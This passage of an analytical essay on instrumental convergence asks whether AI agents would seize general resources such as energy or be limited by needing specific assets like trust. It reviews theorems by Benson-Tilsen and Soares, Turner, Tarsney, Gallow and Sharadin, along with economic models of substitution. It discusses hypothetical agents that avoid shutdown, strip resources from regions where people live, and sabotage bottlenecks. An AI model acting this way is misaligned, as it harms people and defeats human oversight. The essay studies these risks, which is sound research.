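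### Regions, resources and cheap lunches

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) divide the universe into regions. At each step, an agent chooses an action in every region, and the actions available in a region depend on the resources the agent sends there. Some actions use up resources and others produce them. Anything the agent produces or leaves unused goes into a common pool, and the agent can send resources from that pool to any region at the next step. Resources can include technology as well as energy and matter.

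The agent scores the final state of each region separately and adds up the scores. It is indifferent to a region if its score for that region is the same whatever happens there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares asked whether an agent would leave alone the inhabitants of a region it is indifferent to, as some critics of Omohundro had suggested.

Their answer uses the idea of a "cheap lunch", a series of actions in one region that has no lasting cost and gives the agent new resources. Building solar panels is their example, since the panels eventually pay back the energy that went into making them. Now let u be the best total score the agent can reach outside region i without any resources from it. Suppose there is another plan for those outside regions, and a cheap lunch in region i, such that:

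1. The cheap lunch uses only resources that the plan leaves free.
2. The cheap lunch supplies the resources that the plan needs.
3. The plan scores more than u.

If the agent is indifferent to region i, every optimal strategy then takes resources from it. A strategy that takes nothing from region i scores at most u elsewhere, and nothing the agent does inside the region affects its score there, so the plan that uses the region's resources always scores higher. A companion theorem shows that agents that care a little about the region still take resources from it if the gain elsewhere is larger than the most that the region's state could change their score.

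The second condition holds only if resources can be moved. The model also allows resources that can't be, because a resource in the pool may make no new action possible outside the region it came from. Suppose region i is the family doctor's clinic. Her patients' trust makes treatment possible there, but it doesn't help anyone build a bridge somewhere else. But the clinic also contains steel and copper wire, and the theorem applies if those would improve the bridge. One useful, movable resource is enough to give the agent a reason to take something, no matter how many specific assets the region also contains.

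The theorem shows only that the agent takes something. It might remove the wire and leave the rest of the clinic intact. Because the agent scores each region separately and adds up the scores, the model also excludes some goals that depend on specific assets. An agent might value a doctor in one region only if her own patients live in the next, but separate scores can't represent this unless the modeller treats both places as one region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that independent regions are not entirely realistic.

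### The Bit Universe with losses in transfer

To show how much an agent might take, Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a toy example called the Bit Universe. Every region contains m bits, each of which is 0, 1 or destroyed. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to flip a bit between 0 and 1. It wants as many 1s as possible and may care about some regions more than others. If it is indifferent to region h, cares about all the others, and those others start with at least m zeros between them, it will burn every bit in h or all but one.

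In the original version, energy from h is fully usable everywhere. Suppose instead that only a share τ of it is usable outside h. At τ = 1/4, the agent has to burn four bits in h for every bit it changes elsewhere.

The original argument still works with small changes. If eight bits remained in h, the agent could burn them for two more units of usable energy. If any 0 remained elsewhere, the agent could use one unit to turn it into a 1. If none remained, the agent must have burned some bits outside h to power its changes. It could then use one unit to avoid burning one of those bits and, if that bit was a 0, use the other unit to turn it into a 1. Either way it would do better, so an optimal strategy never leaves more than seven bits in h.

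Suppose h has 80 bits and the other regions contain 200 zeros, which all matter equally to the agent. Without touching h, it does best by burning 100 of those zeros and using the energy to turn the other 100 into 1s. Energy from h lets it burn fewer of them:

| τ | Usable energy from h | 1s added elsewhere | Bits burned in h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 140 | 80 |
| 1/4 | 20 | 110 | 80 |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | No reason to burn any |

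Lowering τ from 1 to 1/4 cuts the agent's gain from 40 extra 1s to 10, but the agent still strips every bit in the region because nothing in the model competes with doing so. The agent can act in all regions at once, has no deadline and meets no resistance.

At τ = 0 the agent gains nothing by burning bits in h, but it has no reason to spare them either, because burning them uses no energy. If burning each bit instead uses up c units of energy from elsewhere, the agent gains τ − c per bit, so it strips the region if τ is larger than c and leaves it alone if c is larger. With c = 0.3, the agent leaves the region alone at τ = 1/4, but at τ = 1 it would still gain 0.7 per bit. With c = 0.2 and τ = 1/4, it would destroy all 80 bits to end up with two more 1s. So specificity doesn't protect the region by itself unless it is total, but it lowers the value of c needed to protect it.

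Benson-Tilsen and Soares also treat the effort of collecting resources as decisive. They argue that anyone who expects a powerful AI system with no interest in people to leave people alone has to show that the resources around them aren't worth the effort. Larger supplies in space aren't a sufficient reason, since the system could take both. They doubt that the effort would be great enough to deter it, because a square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds another 100 million joules in plants and other biomass. Energy is about as general as resources get, so the system would have much the same reason to collect it even if other things in the same place had only specialized uses.

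A discount matters more to an agent that values what is in h. Suppose it values a 1 in h at 1 and a 1 in region b at 2, and the only bits it has left to burn are 1s in h. If τ = 1, it can burn one of them to change a 0 in b, losing 1 to gain 2. If τ = 1/4, it would have to burn four, losing 4 to gain 2, so it keeps them. A paperclip maximiser keeps its working factory for the same reason. But the agent would still burn or change nearly all of the 0s in h, so its interest in the region would not help people who wanted the 0s left as they were.

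### Averaging over goals

Most later theorems build on a model by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there. In the form that Thorstad gives, the definition is:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average over goals of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

A goal here is a list of rewards, one for each state, and R(s) is the reward for the present state s. V is the total reward the agent would collect from s onwards by pursuing that goal optimally. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the present state's reward, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. The average weights each goal by its probability.

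Turner and colleagues proved that states with more options have at least as much power for most goals, and that moving towards more options tends to be best. "Most" means that if you reassign any goal's rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting goals will favour the state with more options as the one with fewer. An agent that has shut down can only stay shut down, so most goals favour avoiding shutdown.

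Averaging over many goals can hide how valuable a specific asset is to one of them. Suppose there are 100 equally likely goals, an asset worth 10 for one goal and nothing for the others, and a general resource worth 1 for every goal. The asset's average value is 10 ÷ 100 = 0.1, so the resource is ten times as valuable on average. But an agent with the one goal that the asset serves would value the asset ten times as much as the resource.

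If every goal has its own asset of this kind, each of the 100 agents would prefer its own asset to the general resource. The general resource would still rank first by average value, with an average ten times that of any single asset.

The average is still useful. Somebody who knows nothing about an agent's goal and has to guess whether it will choose the resource or one particular asset should guess the resource, and will be right 99 times in 100. A state that gave access to all 100 assets would also average 10, so POWER does reflect specific assets when a state gives access to many of them. But the resource's high average doesn't imply that it is what each agent most needs.

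Thorstad makes a related objection to the shuffling. An agent acts on the goal it has, even if most rearrangements of that goal would favour something else. The natural reply is that designers may not know which goal their training has produced. If training could easily have produced any of the rearrangements, what most of them favour is a reasonable guide to the risk. But this reply requires evidence about training, which the theorems don't provide.

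He also objects that counting options gives absurd results. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most goals favour going there. Then either the danger has an easy fix, or the states in Dreamland are so alike that their number doesn't matter. If their number doesn't matter, the fact that shutdown is a single state is little evidence about whether agents would avoid it. Counting options is also misleading for specific assets, since a warehouse of a thousand nearly identical bolts could offer more "options" than a clinic.

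Thorstad's remaining objection is that preferring to keep options open is far from planning to disempower humanity, since an agent might keep its options open in order to save whales. Turner and colleagues only conjectured the step from avoiding shutdown to accumulating resources at others' expense. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem fills part of that gap because it covers taking resources from a region where others may live, but only for resources that are useful elsewhere.

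### Power as a wider choice of lotteries

Tarsney defines power in a way that avoids the Dreamland problem. He uses "lottery" to mean a list of possible final outcomes with a probability for each. An agent has more power in one position than in another if it can reach all the lotteries available from the second position and some others as well. Dreamland doesn't give an agent more power than the ordinary rooms in Turner's model, because the agent can't reach all the lotteries from Dreamland that it can reach from the rooms.

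Tarsney then proves that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the position with more power. He assumes that any outcome is as likely as any other to be the agent's favourite, that every pattern of preferences is possible, and that the agent cares about something.

Tarsney gets a stronger result if one position widens the agent's choice in every direction, so that from any lottery it could reach before, the agent can now shift at least a little probability from any outcome to any other. A random agent is then practically certain to choose the wider position, and will accept a small enough sacrifice or risk to get it. He suggests that having more of a general resource might widen an agent's choice in this way, but concedes that this assumption is idealised.

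A specific asset helps an agent reach only some outcomes. Suppose the possible outcomes are a bridge, a heap of paperclips and a clinic whose patients trust their doctor. An agent can already bring about either of the first two for certain, and having the doctor's standing would add the third. If there are no ties, one random agent in three likes the clinic best. The others gain nothing from the doctor's standing and would take it half the time if it were free. Two thirds of agents would therefore accept it for free, but only one third would give up anything to get it. Every agent would give up something for a resource that helped with all outcomes.

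Most real choices are harder to rank, since each option opens some possibilities and closes others. It would be convenient to have a single scale of power that covered them all, but Tarsney proves that there can't be one that reliably predicts what random agents prefer. His proof compares two positions. With ten possible outcomes, they look like this:

- In the first position, the agent can rule out one outcome of its choice, and the other nine are then equally likely.
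- In the second, it can raise one outcome to a probability of 3/12, and each of the other nine has a probability of 1/12.

An easily pleased agent likes nine outcomes and dislikes one. It is certain to get an outcome it likes in the first position but has only an 11/12 chance in the second. A fussy agent likes just one outcome and has a 1/9 chance of getting it in the first position and a 3/12 chance in the second. Random agents will mostly prefer the first position if most of them are easily pleased, and the second if most are fussy. If we know nothing about the agents' goals, we can't tell which kind is more common.

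An agent whose goal depends on one specific asset is likely to be fussy in this sense. There is no general answer to whether it gains more power from a stock of steel or from the doctor's standing, so the convergence thesis does not predict which it will choose.

Absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, avoids this difficulty. Nothing else would serve an agent's goals better, whether those goals are hard or easy to satisfy. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive, so the gaps in the ranking hardly matter if future AI agents have a good chance of obtaining it. If they live among many similarly powerful agents, as people do, Tarsney thinks convergence may be of relatively little use in predicting their behaviour.

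However, absolute power is power over outcomes, and controlling all the world's general resources might not provide it. If an agent could not make these patients trust this doctor, at least one outcome would be beyond its reach, however much steel and energy it owned. Assuming that enough resources bring near-absolute power therefore means assuming that they can replace or recreate almost every specific asset. Bostrom's claims about mature technology give a reason to accept this assumption, but Tarsney's theorems don't.

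### Random desires and later choices

The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, reached a more sceptical result with similar methods. He imagined a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires come at random from the space of all possible desires. In any single choice between two acts, she is as likely to prefer one as the other. With more options or later decisions to consider, he found three biases:

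- Sia tends to choose acts that leave less to chance. An act with a certain result may be very good or very bad by her lights, while the possible results of an uncertain act partly cancel out. The certain act is therefore more often the best available, and also more often the worst.
- In many decisions she tends to keep her present desires. If she changed them, her later self might choose something that she now likes less.
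- She tends to choose acts that allow more choices later. Suppose she can take today's prize or wait for a different one tomorrow, and there are five prizes in all. The first is her favourite only one time in five, so she usually waits.

Acquiring resources is not on the list. Gallow points out that being a billionaire might help him, but he is unlikely to try to become one because the time it would take is worth more to him. Whether a resource is worth pursuing depends on what getting it requires and what else the agent could do.

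A tendency to keep choices open may protect specific assets. If Sia scraps the clinic, she gains some steel but loses every future in which she uses the clinic, and she may be unable to rebuild it. Leaving it alone lets her decide later. Gallow makes a similar point about people, since Sia might face fewer decisions in a future without other deliberating agents. But he also allows that people might threaten her existence and so reduce her later choices.

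A defender of convergence can answer that Gallow's set-up makes resources look less useful than they are. Sia's desires may depend on how she reaches a result as well as on the result. She might love a bridge built with plenty of spare steel and hate an identical bridge built without any. Extra steel then never simply adds to the outcomes she could reach without it, so Tarsney's first theorem doesn't apply. Gallow defends this choice by saying, correctly, that real agents could have such desires. But an agent that mainly cares about results would have more reason to want the steel, and people may be more likely to build such agents.

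### More resources rather than what?

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, asks what it means for acquiring resources to promote a goal. On one common view, an act promotes a goal if it makes success more likely than some baseline. Philosophers have proposed several fixed baselines, such as the chance of success if the agent does nothing, but each gives the wrong answer in some cases. For instance, if doing nothing is the only way to get a job, then doing nothing promotes getting the job, but it can't make success more likely than it would be if the agent did nothing.

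Sharadin solves this by comparing acts in pairs, so that an act promotes a goal only relative to some alternative. The claim that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal is then incomplete without a stated alternative. It is plausible if the alternative is to acquire nothing, but an agent will seldom face only those two options. A preference for extreme over moderate amounts would be far more worrying, but Sharadin argues that many goals don't support it. For example, someone who wants to buy a stick of gum is as likely to succeed with $1 as with $1 million.

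Bostrom's example of the agent that keeps checking its paperclips suggests the reply that a million dollars might very slightly raise the chance of getting the gum, for instance by paying for a second trip if the first packet was empty. This works if "more likely" includes any increase, however small. But, as with Arbital's extra joule, such a slight gain justifies acquiring a fortune only if the agent gives up almost nothing to get it. Sharadin adds that trying to acquire extreme amounts is usually harder and riskier than aiming for moderate ones. So even an agent with an open-ended goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, might sometimes do better to aim for less.

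On another view, an act promotes a goal by making the world match it more closely. Sharadin argues that extra money fails this test too, since a world in which the buyer has another dollar is no closer to one in which he has the gum. Taken alone, this view oddly implies that buying a ticket does not promote the goal of a journey unless holding the ticket already counts as part of the journey. Sharadin notes that its supporters usually combine it with the view based on probability, which again raises the question of what the alternative is.

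When a goal depends on a specific asset, the relevant alternative to acquiring general resources is often working on the asset itself. An agent that wants patients to confide in their doctor could spend the next year acquiring energy or helping the doctor keep their trust. Having more energy might help a little, but acquiring it instead of helping the doctor might make success less likely.

Sharadin describes the intuition that an agent with more energy than it needs could sell the surplus and buy whatever its goal requires. This holds when somebody has the required asset and can transfer it with its value intact. A patient can sell the agent her car but not her confidence in her doctor, and paying her to pretend to have that confidence would not produce it. The agent would have to spend its energy on earning that confidence or on finding something that could take its place.

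## When a need for specific assets limits the demand for general ones

An agent that needs a patient's confidence, which is a specific asset, might use energy and other general resources to earn it, or might find a substitute. If the agent can do either at any scale, more energy will keep helping it, however much its goal depends on confidence. Otherwise, extra energy soon stops making much difference.

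The proportion of a goal's needs that are specific is a poor guide to how much those needs limit the demand for general assets. Under a function that economists use to study production, an agent whose needs are nine-tenths trust and one-tenth energy can easily have plenty of use for extra energy, while an agent with the opposite needs has little.

### Replacing a specific asset

Suppose that an agent's success, Y, depends on how much it has of a general resource, G, and a specific asset, S. The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function combines them like this:

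Y = (a × G^r + (1 − a) × S^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight a, between 0 and 1, reflects how much G matters when the agent has one unit of each. The elasticity of substitution (σ) measures how easily one input can replace the other. If S becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to G, an agent that buys both raises its ratio of G to S by about σ per cent.

At σ = 0 the agent needs G and S in fixed proportions, as a haulage firm needs one driver for each lorry. At σ = 1 the formula would divide by zero, but its limit as σ approaches 1 is Y = G^a × S^(1 − a), which economists call the Cobb-Douglas function. When σ is above 1, an agent with enough G can do without S.

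Let G be energy, with a weight of only 0.1, and let S be trust, which stays at 1. If G is also 1, then Y is 1 whatever σ is. Now raise G to a million. At σ = 0.5, r is −1:

Y = 1 ÷ (0.1/1,000,000 + 0.9) ≈ 1.11

The extra energy has shrunk the first term almost to nothing, but the 0.9 for trust remains, so Y can never exceed 1 ÷ 0.9. At σ = 2, r is 1/2:

Y = (0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9)² ≈ 10,000

The last column below shows how much energy the agent would gather if gathering each extra unit were as bad for it as losing 0.001 units of Y.

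| σ | Y when G is a million | Energy at which the agent stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.11 | 11 |
| 1 | about 4 | about 167 |
| 2 | about 10,000 | It never stops |

Energy has the same weight in every row. The weight determines what a little more energy is worth at the start, while σ determines how quickly that value falls. The millionth unit adds about a tenth as much as the first at σ = 2, but only roughly a trillionth as much at σ = 0.5.

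σ can matter more than large changes in the weight. If energy's weight rises to 0.9 at σ = 0.5, a million units of energy bring Y to only 10. If the weight falls to 0.01 at σ = 2, the same amount brings Y to about 121, so the agent that puts 99 per cent of the weight on trust gains far more from the extra energy.

Bostrom expected resources to cost very little for an agent with mature technology, which would weaken the limit. If each unit cost a thousandth as much, the agent at σ = 0.5 would stop at about 351 units instead of 11. If energy cost nothing, the agent would never stop, because each additional unit would still help slightly.

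But an agent with so little to gain should be easy to deter. Suppose σ = 0.5, the agent already has ten units of energy, and Y measures how much it values the result. Y is about 1.10, and all the other energy in the universe could raise it only to 1.11. The agent would reject a plan to seize that energy if the plan had even a 2 per cent chance of leaving it with nothing.

A low σ also makes the agent want the specific asset more. With one unit of each input, it would trade small amounts at nine units of energy for one of trust. With ten units of energy, still one of trust, and σ = 0.5, that rate rises to 900 for one. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, makes the same point about whole economies, where bottlenecks are scarce and so earn high returns. If an agent's bottleneck is an asset that keeps its value when seized, a low σ gives the agent less reason to take everybody's steel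 but more reason to take that asset. Bottlenecks are also convenient targets for sabotage. Jones warns that breaking a single link can do great damage when the others depend on it.

### Weak links in economic growth

The same function appears in research on how much AI could speed up economic growth. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) models an economy's output as a CES combination of tasks with σ below 1. It calls these tasks "weak links" because the ones that people do worst or most slowly limit total output. In one example, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. People end up doing almost none of the tasks, yet labour still earns about two-thirds of all income, because machines make everything else so cheap that most spending goes on the few tasks left to people. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after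 William Baumol, who noticed that industries with slow productivity growth tend to take up a rising share of the economy.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put numbers on the idea in a preliminary paper, using US data from 1950 onwards. They asked how much output would rise if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of the economy, and nothing else changed:

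output after ÷ output before = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

This is the ceiling from the energy example. With s = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, it gives 1.11.

Jones and Tonetti's main estimates use σ = 0.3. Software is about 2 per cent of the US economy, so free and unlimited software would raise output by less than 1 per cent. Infinite productivity in all human cognitive work, which they represent as a third of the economy, would raise output by just under a fifth. Even automating 95 per cent of tasks would raise output only by a factor of about 3.6.

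These results depend heavily on σ. For the same third of the economy, output rises by 50 per cent at σ = 0.5, more than triples at σ = 0.75, and becomes infinite at σ = 1.

Jones and Tonetti had two main reasons for choosing a low value of σ. One is that most studies of how easily capital replaces labour find elasticities below 1. They cite a review with an average of 0.3 and two recent studies with estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. Those figures should be upper limits for σ, because they include the effect of firms moving tasks from people to machines. The other is that computers' share of income in US business fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent, even though the number of transistors on a chip has grown by a factor of 50 million since the 1970s. If computing power easily replaced other inputs, its share should have risen.

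The fall in that share is the most relevant evidence, because computing power is among the most general resources an AI agent could want. It suggests that, with past technology, people soon needed other things more. But an agent's goal may have a very different σ from the economy's, which reflects what millions of people choose to buy.

Other researchers have used very different values. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) combines cognitive and physical inputs to research with σ = 1 and a weight of 0.7 on cognitive labour. A millionfold increase in cognitive labour would multiply research effort by about 16,000. With the same weight and σ = 0.3, it would multiply research effort by less than 1.7.

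Even within AI research, measurements haven't settled how easily one resource can replace another. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how easily cognitive labour can replace computing power. The two are strong substitutes in their main model, but in another, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, σ is close to zero, meaning that one can barely replace the other. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their data are limited.

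A single value of σ may also be too simple. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's economic effects, uses one constant to describe how well AI and human labour combine, though according to its documentation the real pattern is probably richer and will change over time. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey objects that new ideas in Jones and Tonetti's model improve machines at all tasks at once, whereas real innovators have a strong incentive to work on the bottlenecks. An AI agent would have the same incentive. If it would give up 900 units of energy for one unit of trust, it would also give up a great deal for a way to manage without trust. The measured σ would then reflect only how hard trust was to replace before the agent began looking for substitutes.

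A weak link in these models does not have to be a specific asset. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may still be doing for decades include rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through the night. Any qualified electrician can do the rewiring, so an agent could hire another if one refused. The night care depends on a specific asset if the patient is calm only with a nurse she knows.

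### Producing a specific asset

So far S has stayed at 1. Suppose instead that the agent can make a unit of S from a unit of G. Even with fixed proportions, where neither can replace the other, an agent with a million units of G can turn half of them into S and keep the rest, which raises Y to 500,000. If each unit of S takes nine units of G to make, Y is 100,000. The agent gets less from its resources when S takes more G to make, but as long as that amount is finite, doubling the resources still doubles Y.

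Many specific assets are made from general ones. People build warehouses and bottle moulds from steel and energy, which become specific through the kind of commitment Williamson described. An agent that needs a thousand warehouses needs the steel to build them, so its need for specific assets adds to its demand for general ones.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, proved a similar result for a whole economy. He calls work a bottleneck if output can't grow without limit unless there is more of that work or it becomes infinitely valuable. Growing food and producing energy are probably bottlenecks, while he suggests that literature and hospitality may not be. He then makes two assumptions:

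1. Computer systems can do every kind of work that people do, each for some finite amount of computing power.
2. The supply of computing power grows without limit.

It follows that computers eventually do at least some of all bottleneck work. If all work is a bottleneck, output becomes:

output = A × (computing power + computing power needed to match what people do)

A is a constant. Before this point, an economy might combine people and computers in fixed proportions, or in any of the ways in the table above. Afterwards, output rises in line with computing power whatever the original σ was.

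Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) makes the same objection to Jones and Tonetti, saying that the elasticity "ceases to matter" once the weak links are no longer human labour. Its author expects robots to do general physical work about as well as people by around 2030, and thinks the remaining limits will be things like energy. If this bold forecast is right, the bottleneck will itself be a general resource, and agents with many different goals will want more of it.

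Jones and Tonetti's model reaches the same end point. In one version, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. If machines can eventually do every task, growth accelerates without limit and income becomes infinite before 2060, which could not happen in a real economy. If people must always do 3 per cent of tasks, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti put at half a per cent a year.

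In a slower version based on US business as a whole, growth is almost the same for the next 75 years whether or not machines can eventually do everything. Similarly, two agents might gather energy at the same rate for years, so an observer couldn't tell from this behaviour that one of them needs something energy can never produce.

When σ is low, the last few tasks to be automated matter most. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, argue that automating them removes the final bottlenecks, so slow automation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth. On that view, bottlenecks delay the gains and then make them arrive more suddenly. An agent might likewise have little use for extra energy until it learned to produce its last scarce asset, and then have a use for as much as it could get. Low demand for resources would therefore be poor evidence that the agent's demand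 would stay low.

Restrepo's first assumption is the one that specific assets might violate. He considers the objection that a therapist's empathy may be impossible to replicate, and replies that enough computing power could make up for its absence. An AI therapist could be available at any hour, know its patient perfectly and never get tired. This reply is convincing if the patient wants to feel less anxious.

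The argument is less convincing where people value something because a person does it. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, give the example of professional sport, which people watch partly for the human struggle. They also mention rare earth minerals, which computing power can't create, and positional goods, which people value for being better than what others have. Only one team can win a final, however much energy is available to build stadiums. However, they point out that an economy may be able to keep growing without every kind of work, as long as computers can expand enough kinds to make up for the lack of the rest. An agent with a broad goal could likewise concentrate on the parts that energy can advance.

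Some assets can only be produced slowly. Suppose an agent needs equal amounts of trust and energy, and trust grows by at most 5 per cent a year, however much energy the agent puts into it. Starting with one unit of each, the agent could use 1.05 units of energy after a year and about 132 after a century. If it had a million units, almost all of them would go unused throughout that time. Jones's examples of weak links include the machines from the Dutch company ASML that chipmakers use to print circuits. A buyer couldn't build one of these machines within a month, even with plenty of steel and energy.

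Slow production limits what an agent can use now, but not what it may eventually want. An agent that feared rivals would take all the energy first might stockpile enough for the next century. The limit is therefore more reliable for an agent that has a deadline or can count on buying energy later.

### Four goals

Replaceability and producibility sort goals differently from a simple count of specific needs.

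| Goal | Specific assets it needs | Can general resources replace them? | Can general resources produce them? | Limit on demand for general resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making paperclips | Machines, warehouses | Mostly | Yes | None |
| Proving theorems | Mathematical skill, specialised software | Partly | Mostly | None while theorems remain |
| Running a hospital that people choose to use | Patients' trust, experienced teams | Partly | Slowly | Rises as trust grows |
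| Being someone's friend | That person's affection, a shared past | No | Only slightly | Low |

The assets in a paperclip factory may all be specific, since its machines are useless for anything else. But an agent can make all of these machines from metal and energy, so owning a factory doesn't reduce the agent's demand for either.

Proving theorems takes skill, which an agent can't get from steel. It can get some of the way with computing power, because a longer search can replace some of a mathematician's insight, and an agent can run as many copies of a good program as its hardware allows. An agent that wanted to prove as many theorems as possible would therefore want a lot of computing power, while one that wanted to prove a single theorem would need no more proofs once it had succeeded. People could remain a bottleneck if the goal were to prove theorems that mathematicians find interesting.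 Jones includes deciding which hypothesis to test among the tasks people must still do. But an agent that chose theorems by its own taste would not need mathematicians to judge which ones were interesting.

The hospital is harder to classify. An agent could use energy and steel to build wards and scanners, and better treatment would attract some patients who didn't particularly trust the staff. Others would wait to see how their neighbours fared. The agent could fill its beds faster by closing every other hospital in the region, but then its patients wouldn't have chosen it. The agent's demand for buildings and equipment would grow only as fast as people's willingness to come, and would level off once the hospital was treating everyone who needed care.

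Friendship with a particular person is the clearest case of a low limit. Some resources help, such as free time and the fare for a visit. Beyond that, a resource such as a power station would add almost nothing to the friendship, and the agent can't copy the friend's affection or replace it with someone else's. The agent might still want resources to keep the friend safe, and that demand could be much harder to satisfy.

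## Intelligence and skill as transferable assets

Intelligence seems useful even for goals that steel and energy barely advance. An agent that wanted to remain someone's friend would gain little from a power station, but better judgement might help it a lot, because it would benefit from working out what that person needed and what might threaten them. An agent making paperclips or running a hospital would want more intelligence too.

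This makes intelligence a good candidate for the most general asset. It helps an agent choose better plans, whatever its goal, and can also help it get other resources. An agent good at engineering can design a machine it lacks, and one good with people may persuade them to give it what they wouldn't sell.

Intelligence in software has the further advantage that it can be used in two places at once, unlike the steel in a girder. Someone who copies a skilled program gets nearly all of its usefulness, so τ is close to 1, and the original still works as before. Bostrom suggests that advanced software agents might also swap memories and download skills. A program's owner may lose money if a rival uses a copy, but he keeps the skill. An agent that wants more intelligence in this form may therefore have little reason to deprive anyone else of it, though it will still want the chips and electricity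 to run each copy.

### When more intelligence isn't worth having

Bostrom thought that the value of better reasoning and information depended on an agent's goal and situation. In the standard model of decision-making:

value of information = expected result of the best decision with it − expected result of the best decision without it

Suppose an agent has to send a lorry down one of two roads, and one of them, equally likely to be either, is closed. The agent gains 10 if the lorry arrives and nothing if it doesn't. It can expect to gain 5 if it guesses and 10 if it knows which road is open, so the knowledge is worth 5. But if a local driver will tell it which road is open for 1, the agent should spend no more than 1 on finding out for itself. Reliable expert advice can therefore replace an agent's own intelligence. The information is worth nothing once the lorry has left and can't turn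 back.

Intelligence also takes time and effort to acquire, and storage and processing to maintain. Some improvements in reasoning bring no benefit. An agent with inconsistent probabilities, for example, could lose money to a clever bookmaker, but it may have little reason to correct them if it never bets. Bostrom adds that an agent might want to remain ignorant of certain facts, either because it values ignorance in itself or because ignorance helps it in dealing with others.

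He gives the example of the sea squirt. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its brain. It needed the brain mainly to find a place to settle, and it settles only once. An agent that has already committed most of its resources may likewise need less intelligence than one that still has its main choices to make.

Bostrom makes an exception for an agent with fairly unbounded goals and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence. It would value cognitive enhancement very highly, because being first might let it shape the future as it liked. Bostrom worries most about such agents, so the limits he describes offer the least reassurance about them.

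### What workers lose when they change jobs

Economists have measured how well human skills transfer by following people who lost their jobs. *The Causes and Consequences of Economic Restructuring* (Figura and Wascher, 2008) examines 17 US industries, including airlines and textile mills, where employment growth fell sharply after 2000 and stayed low. Workers displaced from these industries earned 15.5 per cent less on average in their next jobs. Earnings fell by 21.2 per cent for the 70 per cent who moved to another industry, and by 3.3 per cent for those who stayed in the same one.

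If pay reflects what people produce, these workers kept about 79 per cent of their productive value when they changed industry. That is far more than the 35 per cent of book value that plant and equipment would fetch in the average bankruptcy, although wages and resale prices aren't strictly comparable. Figura and Wascher warn that some of the lost pay may have been a share of the old employer's profits, in which case the figures overstate the loss of skill. The figures also exclude time between jobs, which averaged more than 35 weeks for workers displaced from these industries in 2001–2003.

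It is not obvious why experienced workers lose so much. In *Firm-Specific Human Capital*, Lazear (2003) found it hard to think of important skills that were useful to only one firm. The usual examples, such as knowing where the toilets are, seemed too trivial to explain large losses. He proposed that all skills might be general, in Becker's sense that other firms can use them, but that each firm needs a different mixture. His example was a Silicon Valley start-up that made tax software, whose managers had to know some tax law, economics and Java programming. Many firms wanted each of these skills, but hardly any wanted all three in the same proportions.

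With two skills, A and B, Lazear's formula for a worker's potential earnings is:

earnings = λ × A + (1 − λ) × B

The weight λ, between 0 and 1, differs from firm to firm. Suppose a manager has 8 units of programming skill (A) and 2 of tax knowledge (B), and her firm's λ is 0.8. She earns 6.8. If she loses that job and the best one she can find has a λ of 0.5, she earns 5, a loss of about 26 per cent. In a city with more software firms, she might find a job with a λ of 0.7 and earn 6.2. The same skills are therefore less specific where there are more jobs to choose from.

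Gathmann and Schönberg (2008), in *How General is Human Capital?*, measured how far apart occupations are. They combined surveys of 30,000 German employees about the tasks they did at work with the job histories of more than 100,000 workers between 1975 and 2001. In a simple version of their model, each occupation gives some weight to analytical tasks and the rest to manual ones:

share of skill transferred = 1 − difference between the two occupations' analytical weights

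Someone who moves from an occupation with an analytical weight of 0.75 to one with a weight of 0.5 keeps 75 per cent of the transferable skill. On the full measure, bakers and cooks did very similar work, while the move between the least similar occupations in the data was from banker to unskilled construction worker.

Gathmann and Schönberg estimated that a university graduate displaced after ten years in an occupation would lose 12.3 per cent of wages after moving to a similar occupation and 30.1 per cent after moving to a distant one. They consider these figures lower bounds because the estimates leave out the loss of a job that happened to suit the worker. Only about 14 per cent of graduates' wage growth from accumulated skill over ten years came from skills tied to a single occupation, while 40 per cent came from skills that carried over to similar work and the rest came from general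 experience. In the version of the study published in 2010, they attributed up to 52 per cent of overall wage growth to these partly portable skills.

People can carry much of their skill from one use to another, but others can use it only by employing them, as with Becker's machinist. A skill built into software is not tied to its holder in this way.

### How even an AI system's skills are

In Lazear's formula, the loss from moving disappears if a worker has equal amounts of both skills. A worker with 5 units of each would earn 5 at every firm, whatever its λ. People seldom come close to this balance across many skills, because each takes years of practice. An AI system might come closer, since its developers can train it for many occupations at once.

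Scores on benchmarks, the standard tests for AI systems, could help show how transferable intelligence is across tasks. Researchers can use factor analysis, a statistical method, to see whether one underlying ability accounts for most of the differences between systems' scores. If it does, a system that beats another at mathematics will usually beat it at law and programming as well.

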